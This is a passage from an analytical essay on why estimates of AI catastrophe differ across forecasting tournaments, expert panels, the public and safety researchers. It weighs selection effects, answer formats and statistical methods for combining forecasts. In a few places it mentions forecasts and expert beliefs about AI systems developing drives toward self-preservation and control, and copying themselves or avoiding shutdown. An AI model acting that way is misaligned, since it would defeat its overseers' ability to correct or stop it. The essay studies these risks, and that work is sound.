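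One could try to choose between the groups by comparing their accuracy. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the groups' scores. Experts answering questions in their own subject did almost exactly as well as superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress on four AI benchmarks, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters more so. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

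That supports the experts' knowledge of AI, but it is little evidence of how accurate their extinction estimates are. Across the tournament, people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

Readers often choose a panel without saying so. The introduction to the Delphi study cites the tournament for "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI this century and attributes the figure to "forecasters". That figure came from the AI experts, and the superforecasters' 0.38% does not appear beside it. The choice can also change a conclusion. Rodriguez mentioned that when the economist Matt Clancy studied whether faster scientific progress is good on balance, his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

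### One panel, several questions

Estimates from a single panel can differ even more than estimates from two pools. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about major risks, including the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert's estimate was 62%.

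Both the experts and the panel's superforecasters gave such an event, if it ever happened, about a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. For the experts, this implies a chance of roughly 15% by then. The same experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths or $100 billion to hundreds of millions of deaths thus lowered their estimate by a factor of at least 15.

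The superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance by 2050, higher than the experts' figure and the public's 35%. Superforecasters are therefore not more optimistic than experts about every kind of harm from AI, and their low figures in the 2022 tournament may reflect doubts about extreme outcomes in particular. The institute's summary of the 2026 results doesn't give the superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe, or separate estimates for the four groups of experts. The four groups made similar forecasts about AI's progress, but this doesn't show that they agree about catastrophe.

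The date and the assumed pace of progress also have large effects. In the slow scenario, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, the median chance of an AI catastrophe rises after 2030 to 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, it rises to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

Even the slow-progress scenario includes quite capable AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised similar scenarios in an earlier round of questions. In the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and people who expected less progress than that had no better option to choose. One of the panel's organisers replied that some members thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Either way,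 the 2% is not an estimate for a world in which AI stops improving.

The 2% and the 10% can't be compared directly with the 2022 figures, because each assumes a particular pace of progress. A rough overall figure is possible, though. In the earlier round, the average expert expected 28% of the panel to say in 2030 that slow progress fitted best, and 23% to choose rapid progress, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. Suppose these shares are treated as probabilities, and the risk under moderate progress is 5%. The overall risk by 2100 is then

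$$0.28 \times 2\% + 0.49 \times 5\% + 0.23 \times 10\% \approx 5\%.$$

This figure lies between the 2022 superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12%, for a catastrophe with the same threshold and end date. It is only a rough guide, because the 5% for moderate progress is a guess and a share of votes is not a probability. Two people could both predict that a scenario will get 40% of the votes, even if one is 90% sure that it will narrowly win and the other is 60% sure. The institute first reported the shares as probabilities and changed the wording after critics pointed out the mistake.

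### A lower bar for catastrophe

The Delphi study produced much higher estimates for a much earlier date. Its experts estimated that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, assuming that companies and governments took no new measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page that presents the study, puts this finding first. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

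The Delphi team defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally serious harm of another kind, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. The Delphi team noted this difference and reported that the tournament's estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The financial threshold is especially low by comparison. The team first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. In 2025, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI. The median expert on the institute's panel expected that figure to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. Ordinary fraud could therefore come close to counting as a catastrophe, although not all of those losses would be due to AI.

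Experts gave their answers in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw the group's answers and one another's anonymous reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The published probabilities are means, so a few very worried people could have raised them.

The pool of participants may also have raised the numbers. The team sent 826 invitations to people who were in its own database or recommended by participants, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants presumably came through the public form or personal contacts. The team warns that people who put themselves forward may be more worried than other experts.

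Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had a somewhat different panel, with between 34 and 163 members. The team thought that specialists might be particularly worried about their own subjects. There is at least one sign of the opposite. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, but its own specialists' ratings placed it only twentieth for severity. (A person can be very concerned about a common harm that is rarely severe, so the two rankings don't measure quite the same thing.)

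The $100 billion threshold allows a rough comparison with the institute's panel, whose answers implied about a 15% chance of the smaller harm event by 2031. The likeliest of the Delphi study's 24 risks had a 21.5% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, so the chance that at least one of them does is at least that high. Since 50 deaths were enough to qualify for the institute's question, the Delphi experts seem to have been more worried. But the Delphi experts could also count harms to democracy or privacy, and their figures are means. With a similar financial threshold and date, the two panels' estimates differ by a factor of perhaps two, far less than the headline numbers do.

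### The same people, asked twice

The answer format can matter more than anything discussed so far. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. When asked for a percentage, respondents gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

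The institute then asked them for odds in the form "1 in X", and showed them the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a drop by a factor of 750,000. The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Karger emphasised the examples. When the institute removed the least likely examples in a follow-up, several people again chose the lowest number on offer, perhaps meaning only that extinction was extremely unlikely. The original 2% has the same weakness, because someone who thinks in whole percentages has few ways to express a very small chance. Karger mentioned Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist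 about the risk of human extinction from AI and put it at about 15%.

Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. AI catastrophe has no known figure to compare estimates with, so the experiment can't show whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is the better estimate.

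As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities and might change their answers less. The experts may also have anchored on earlier forecasts, because the tournament's background material on AI listed seven, four of them exactly 5%. Everyone in the tournament received the same material, so it can explain the gap between the groups only if experts relied on it more.

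### The pools compared

The table also includes the machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey and the safety leaders at the Summit on Existential Security, both discussed earlier. Figures are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Pool | How people joined | When | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Outreach, contacts and applications, then screening | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
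| | | | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Past accuracy, then invitation | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| | | | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| General public | Online research platform | Published 2023 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% as a percentage; 1 in 30 million as odds, with examples |
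| Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | Referral, chosen for their worry | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration | Chosen for their doubts; mostly superforecasters | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Machine-learning researchers | Invitation to all authors at six venues | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
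| Experts in the Delphi study | Database, recommendations, public form and contacts | September–November 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or equivalent harm by 2030, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 risks; highest 21.5% (means) |
| AI safety leaders | Attendance at an invited summit | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Experts on the longitudinal panel | Recruitment from four fields | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |

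The gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament clearly comes from differences between the two groups, since the question, date and format were the same for both. Those differences include what the groups know and whom they talk to, as well as how they were selected. The gap in the adversarial collaboration also comes from differences between the groups, but there the organisers had chosen people because they disagreed.

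The size of that gap also depends on the period the question covers. When the institute asked the two groups about the next 1,000 years, and about a broader set of outcomes that included AI halving the world's population, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Most of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could do enormous harm, but probably not in this century.

Definitions and dates explain most of the difference between the Delphi study's estimates and the tournament's. The death toll being forecast also matters within the tournament, where AI experts thought AI was four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone, and superforecasters thought it nearly six times as likely.

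The safety leaders' 25% is harder to break down, because it covers disempowerment and causes other than AI. The median expert on the longitudinal panel attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming rapid progress. Applying that share to the safety leaders' figure would give about 17% for AI, still more than three times the machine-learning researchers' 5%. The choice of panel probably explains a good part of the remaining difference, although the safety leaders also answered more than two years later.

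Timing also makes it hard to compare the tournament with the longitudinal panel. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the panel answered more than three years later, after rapid progress in AI. If that progress made everyone more worried, a 2026 panel that gives about the same figure as a 2022 panel may consist of people who were less worried to begin with.

The odds experiment has little bearing on which pool is more worried, because nearly all the other groups gave probabilities in the ordinary way. It does make the level of every estimate doubtful. The AI experts of 2022 were almost certainly more worried than the superforecasters, but their 3% estimate might have been much lower if the institute had asked for odds.

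The institute's data may already allow a cleaner comparison. In 2026 the institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public its question about AI catastrophe in the same few weeks, with the same scenarios. Separate figures for the superforecasters and each of the four expert groups would show whether the 2022 gap has lasted, and whether economists and computer scientists who agree about AI's progress also agree about its dangers.

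## Whether concern comes from knowledge or from self-selection

People who know the arguments about AI risk best are usually the most worried about it. Safety researchers give higher risk estimates than other computer scientists. In Grace's survey, the median estimate was 9% among AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. This may be because the arguments are good and persuade the people who study them, or because people who are already inclined to worry are more likely to study them.

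A single survey can produce the same results whether studying the arguments makes people worried or being worried leads people to study them. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers have studied the arguments closely, and that 12 of those 20 are worried, compared with 8 of the other 80. Perhaps only 10 of the 100 were worried at first, 20 people took up the subject for reasons unrelated to their views, and studying it convinced another 10 of them. Or perhaps 20 were worried from the start, nobody changed their mind, and the worried researchers were six times as likely to study the arguments (12 of the 20 worried researchers did, compared with 8 of the 80 others).

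The two explanations predict different histories. If the arguments persuade people, risk estimates should rise as people learn, even among those who had no particular wish to study, and sceptics who study at length should end up closer to the specialists. If worried people select themselves, their estimates should be high before they start, and sceptics who read the same material should finish roughly where they began. Both processes probably affect many people, as when a slightly worried student reads a book, becomes more worried, and reads another.

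### Two camps among AI experts

Field studied what separates worried AI experts from the rest. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. The fellowship that most of the safety researchers came from also funded the work. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews with AI researchers, then turned the main ones into nine statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

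The answers formed two loose clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer safety terms. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. But many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

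According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents had "heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would pursue similar sub-goals. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The other 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

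Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. However, the safety researchers alone could produce most of the −0.23. They made up 9% of the sample, and they rated the "overstated" statement about 1.7 points lower than everyone else did. If they also knew instrumental convergence about two points better on its five-step scale, that would be enough for a correlation of roughly −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference at all among academics and engineers. (The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are exact sevenths, so they probably come from just seven people.)

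Another belief could also explain both the knowledge and the worry. The safety researchers were much more inclined than the academics to agree that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, with average ratings of 3.6 and 2.4. Someone who thinks today's methods will never produce AGI has little reason to worry or to look up what instrumental convergence means. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what each person believed before learning the terms, but Field asked only about the present.

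Field included a small experiment in which respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading a randomly assigned short text. The texts were a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning about new technologies by Bill Joy, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and, for comparison, a *Wired* news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Worry rose slightly after the reading, but the change could easily have been due to chance. This counts slightly against the idea that experts are calm only because they haven't read the arguments, but the evidence is weak because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes.

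### Eighty hours of argument

The adversarial collaboration gave participants far more time. Over eight weeks in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had its 11 concerned specialists and 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) read background material, argue online and hold video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would most change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

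The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. On the log-odds scale, the groups closed about 8% of the distance between them. Many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard during the project.

This makes it hard to argue that sceptics are unconcerned only because nobody has explained the danger to them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have led to agreement when 50 to 100 hours had not. Karger and colleagues had found just as little convergence in the 2022 tournament.

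The collaboration provides much less evidence about whether the arguments persuade people in general, because the institute wanted participants who disagreed strongly. Forecasters already persuaded by the arguments would not have qualified as sceptics. If the case for AI risk convinced half of the forecasters who studied it, a project that recruited its sceptics from the other half would find that it convinced hardly any of them. The concerned specialists had presumably also met the standard objections long before and kept their views.

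Some stubbornness is also normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars in various disputes about whether working with an opponent had shifted either side's beliefs. About 34% said it had, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Most of the disagreement between the two AI groups did not come from their short-run forecasts. Resolving even one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. Among the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. They wanted a demonstration, while the concerned group was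 more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected another more intelligent newcomer to be dangerous too. Participants seem to have had these habits of mind before they joined the project, which makes self-selection more plausible. Someone who trusts long theoretical arguments is more likely both to accept the case for AI risk and to enjoy studying it.

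One reader of the institute's summary thought the difference came from the positions. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, usually in several steps, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another reader accepted this, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that an argument is not good enough. That objection would be powerful if the institute had picked the forecasters at random, but it is weaker because the institute chose them for their doubts.

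The groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next 1,000 years (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics). Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

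People who did not understand the case for danger probably would not have put the 1,000-year figure at 30%. Much of the disagreement is about speed, but instrumental convergence, which Field's respondents knew little about, concerns what AI systems would try to do rather than how soon they could do it.

### The philosophers who study God

Philosophy has a similar gap between specialists and their colleagues, and how it arose is better documented. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 academic philosophers, in which 18.9% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards theism. In the pair's earlier survey, in 2009, 72.3% of the 47 philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of the other respondents (De Cruz, 2018, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*).

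A 2009 post on the blog What's Wrong with the World argued that specialists in the philosophy of religion understand the arguments for God best, so if they are more likely to be theists, most other philosophers must be too confident in atheism. The post attributed the specialists' belief to their knowledge. People make the same inference when they say that AI safety researchers are worried because they have read the relevant work.

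De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion, 85 of them theists, why they had chosen the field and how their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason, and 33% mentioned philosophical interest. Eleven of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. Without these changes, there would have been 86 believers instead of 85. Changes of mind therefore can't explain why theists, most of whom already believed, are so common in the field.

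The same counts show, however, that people who began as non-believers were more than twice as likely to switch as those who began as believers. Of the 32 initial non-believers, 11 (34%) became theists, while 12 of the 86 initial believers (14%) became atheists or agnostics. This is what one would expect if the arguments for theism were persuasive, but there were too few initial non-believers to change the overall balance.

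Even that is uncertain, since some of the 11 may have become religious first and taken up the subject because of their faith. People who lost their faith may also have lost interest in the subject and left the field, in which case De Cruz could not have surveyed them. The calculation also leaves out 21 respondents whose beliefs were unspecified or harder to classify.

Finding that people worried about AI before specialising in it wouldn't show that they worried before hearing the arguments. Many children grow up in a religion years before they hear a philosophical argument about God, but few grow up expecting AI to end the world. Someone who is already worried on the first day of a safety course probably became worried through a book, a talk or a friend. Most of BlueDot's new entrants wanted a safety career before the course began, but earlier arguments may have persuaded them.

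De Cruz does not think self-selection alone gives specialists reason to doubt their own conclusions. She is more troubled by how few positions the field considers, since nearly all its members come from Christianity or scientific naturalism. She compares this to choosing carefully among three answers to a puzzle, then discovering that the book is missing pages and there were thirty answers. Sempere makes a similar complaint about AI risk, that there are objections nobody has developed.

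### Asking the same people again

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show directly whether their views changed, but not always why. Among philosophers who answered Bourget and Chalmers's survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions shifted by less than 2 percentage points, and the largest shift was 5.9. These are net figures, so people who moved in opposite directions cancel out, but they show that established academics, at least, rarely change their minds in the same direction.

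Forecasters can change their views faster when events move quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 members of its longitudinal panel gave in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

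The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. Progress in AI is the most likely cause, since nobody had assigned them any reading. If so, that progress did more to bring these groups together than months of debate did for the forecasters arguing about extinction. But the question was about how much AI would matter, and a person can expect an enormous impact without expecting a disaster.

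Before the Harvard audience heard about an hour of arguments about disaster, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how much people already knew about the subject and how high they put the risk. Self-selection may explain this apparent departure from the usual pattern, since everyone in the room had chosen to hear about AI killing everyone. Worry may have drawn in newcomers, while experts may have had other reasons to come. After the talk, the correlation was −0.25, meaning that people who had known more beforehand tended to give lower estimates. Newcomers had raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points and become more confident in their answers. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from that of the occasion.

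Experiments can rule out self-selection by randomly assigning what people read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about existential risk, while others read about present harms or benefits, or saw no headlines. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale, the effect could not be distinguished from chance after correcting for the number of tests. Reading about AI risk can therefore make people more worried, at least slightly and for a short time, even when they did not choose to read about it.

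Whether reading an argument for AI risk raises or lowers people's estimates of that risk may depend on whether counterarguments come with it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll of about 570 Americans, who estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, read one argument, and answered again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an early round of 40 people, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

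The poll gives other reasons to be careful about what counts as persuasion. One of the eleven texts said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, and it still did better than two of the real arguments at raising estimates of doom. The text that did worst cited the opinions of experts. A reader suggested that this was because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, which was lower than many participants' own first answers. (The median first answer was 11%.)

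Well-known researchers have changed their minds too. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. He had spent decades building neural networks by then, so his alarm can't explain why he entered the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to speed up AGI before he began warning about it. These cases show that worry can come after expertise, but counting them would not show how often it does, because a famous scientist who becomes alarmed attracts much more attention from reporters than a worried researcher who becomes less worried.

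### A study that could separate the explanations

None of these experiments gave AI experts enough time to learn the subject properly. A better one would start from a list of people who understand machine learning but have read little about AI risk, such as doctoral students at a dozen universities. Researchers would record everyone's estimate of the risk, offer everyone the same pay, and assign them to courses at random. One group would spend 40 hours on the strongest arguments for AI risk, another 40 hours on the strongest arguments against it, and a third would study something unrelated.

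The unrelated course matters because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if they haven't changed their minds. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studies how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, controls for this by having some participants discuss an irrelevant topic with the AI, such as cats versus dogs.

Everyone, including those who had dropped out, would answer again at the end of the course and a year or two later. Leaving out the dropouts would reintroduce self-selection, because students who found the material silly would be the most likely to quit.

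If knowledge explains the specialists' worry, the course on the case for AI risk should raise estimates well above those of the third group, and the opposing course should lower them by less. If each course moves people equally far in its own direction, people tend to believe whatever they study. That would help explain why safety researchers are worried but give outsiders little reason to adopt their estimates. If neither course has much effect, self-selection or the influence of colleagues would have to explain most of the gap.

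The same study could measure self-selection. After the courses, researchers could offer the third group free books about AI safety and see whether people with higher first estimates were more likely to take them. They could also check a few years later who had applied for safety jobs. They could test the influence of colleagues by having some students work alone and others join a group led by a tutor who is worried about AI risk.

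The experiment would not need to be enormous. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, about 140 students in each of the three groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%, which is roughly a quarter of the log-odds distance between the machine-learning researchers' 5% and the safety leaders' 25%. Writing the course against AI risk may be harder. If Sempere is right that critics have put much less work into their side, somebody would first have to pay them to develop it.

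## What selection does to combined estimates, and how to correct for it

Until someone runs an experiment like that, anyone who wants a single figure for the risk has to combine estimates that selection has shaped. Averaging works well when errors are random, because high and low estimates offset each other. Selection pushes many estimates in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove the bias.

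### More answers from the same pool

A larger sample doesn't remove this bias and only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Suppose all informed people would average 5%, but a pool's estimates average 25%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of 25 randomly chosen pool members will typically differ from 25% by about 4 points, and the average of 2,500 by about 0.4. At either sample size, the estimate will be 20 points too high on average.

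Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much damage this can do. He wrote the error of any sample average as a product of three terms:

$$\text{sample mean} - \text{population mean} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population that answered, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answering and opinion. The equation is the earlier participation formula with actual responses in place of probabilities of answering. It is exact as long as people's recorded answers match their real opinions. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ very close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves.

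Meng's example was the 2016 American presidential election. He supposed that pollsters had together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, and that $\rho$ for supporting Donald Trump was −0.005, roughly what he had estimated from a large election survey. In a tied race, $\rho$ would have that value if 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered and 1.05% of everyone else did. The polls would then put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. A random sample of about 400 people would be just as accurate on average, yet a pollster who ignored selection would report a margin of error below 0.1 points for the 2.3 million responses. A small biased sample is less misleading, because its wide margin of error often still includes the true value.

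The same arithmetic applies to Grace's survey of AI researchers, in which 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share was 48%, and the 2,778 answers gave an estimate about as accurate as 25 answers from a random sample. If they were only 1.1 times as likely to answer, the equivalent random sample would be about 450.

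Meng's equation has limits, which came up in a dispute about vaccination surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) used it to explain why two very large surveys had overestimated uptake by double digits. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied that one of the surveys did well at its intended goals. They pointed out that the framework applies only to estimates of the level of something in a population and leaves out errors in the answers. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) likewise suggests that such surveys may still reveal comparative patterns.

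Both points apply to AI. A panel that overstates the risk may still show whether worry is rising, if its bias stays about the same from year to year. Correcting for selection would not explain why members of the public gave 2% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 30 million when asked for odds.

### Three pools, one number

Suppose three pools estimate the risk of catastrophe at 25%, 5% and 0.4%. Their arithmetic mean is about 10% and their median is 5%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 1 to 3, 1 to 19 and 1 to 249. The cube root of 3 × 19 × 249 is about 24, so the combined odds are about 1 to 24, or a probability of 4%.

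The results change if an organiser counts one pool twice, perhaps by treating safety researchers at companies and at non-profits as two groups.

| Method | Each pool once | 25% pool twice | 0.4% pool twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Median | 5% | 15% | 2.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 6.5% | 2.3% |

The same three opinions can therefore produce a combined estimate anywhere from 2.3% to 15%. The result depends heavily on the weights, and when an organiser averages everyone who took part, recruitment determines those weights.

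The methods also differ in which pool influences them most. If the least worried pool lowered its estimate from 0.4% to 0.04%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, but the geometric mean would fall from 4% to 1.9%. People who prefer the geometric mean see this as an advantage, because someone with good evidence that a risk is tiny should be able to affect the result. *Average probabilities, not log odds* disagrees. For a reader who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and has no idea which to trust, it recommends the arithmetic mean of 5.5% over the geometric mean of 3.2%.

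That advice seems right for a reader who thinks one of the two experts is correct and can't tell which, but it doesn't address selection. The arithmetic mean is most sensitive to a pool that has attracted unusually worried people, while the geometric mean is more sensitive to one that has attracted people unusually sure nothing will happen.

### When agreement is evidence

When nearly everyone in a field agrees on a claim, how much a reader should learn from that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing such agreement if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the reader's prior odds by this ratio gives their new odds.

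Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. If only people who already believe this enter the field, perhaps 95% of its members will endorse the claim whether or not it is true. A member's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 1 (its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false), and the reader should stay at 10%. If members are slightly more likely to notice a mistake and leave, so that 90% would endorse a false claim, the ratio is 1.06 and the reader should move to 10.5%.

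The result changes if the reader also knows how many people turned the argument down. Suppose ten capable people study it, each judging it separately. Each has a 40% chance of accepting it if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and everyone who accepts it joins the field. If four of the ten join, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^4 \left(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right)^6 \approx 2.8,$$

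which raises the reader's 10% to 24%. If two join, the ratio is 0.4 and the reader should drop to about 4%. The field is unanimous in both cases.

This calculation depends heavily on how many of those who accept the argument join the field. If only half do, the chance that any one person joins is 20% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. Two joiners out of ten then give a ratio of about 1.6, which raises the reader's estimate to 15%. Gates's interviews with AI researchers showed that people stay out of safety work for many reasons besides disbelief, so the number who join is a poor guide unless someone also asks those who didn't join what they concluded.

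The example also assumes that the ten people judged the argument separately, but real researchers read the same books and talk to each other. Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that agreement adds nothing when an outsider could have predicted it with certainty. He imagines that one person tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of others go by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two about equally likely, because the millions together count as one opinion.

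Barnett was answering the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who pointed out that people who rely on someone else's view have often checked it, or at least checked that the source is reliable, so their agreement adds some evidence. Barnett's account can accommodate this, since nobody could be sure in advance that the check would succeed. In *When experts disagree*, Coady gives a different defense of counting how many experts hold each view. He accepts that this is often a bad way to choose between experts, but rejects the general principle about non-independent opinions that Alvin Goldman had used to argue against it.

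By Barnett's standard, a safety researcher who runs a test on a current AI system that an argument could fail provides more evidence than one who repeats the argument after learning it in a course. Counting worried researchers gives both the same weight.

A field can end up one-sided even if everyone in it reasons well. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* describes a world in which all experts are perfectly rational and start with the same beliefs and values. They happen to come across different evidence, and those whose evidence makes a subject look important choose to study it. One reader objected that rational people would share their evidence until they agreed. The author replied that they would have to share every belief faster than new evidence arrived. The specialists in that world have good evidence, but much of the evidence on the other side is held by people who work on something else.

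### Reweighting by known traits

The most familiar correction gives more weight to groups that a sample underrepresents, such as women in Pew's survey of AI experts. This requires knowing each group's share of both the sample and the field. It also works only if, within each group, the people who answered have similar views to those who didn't.

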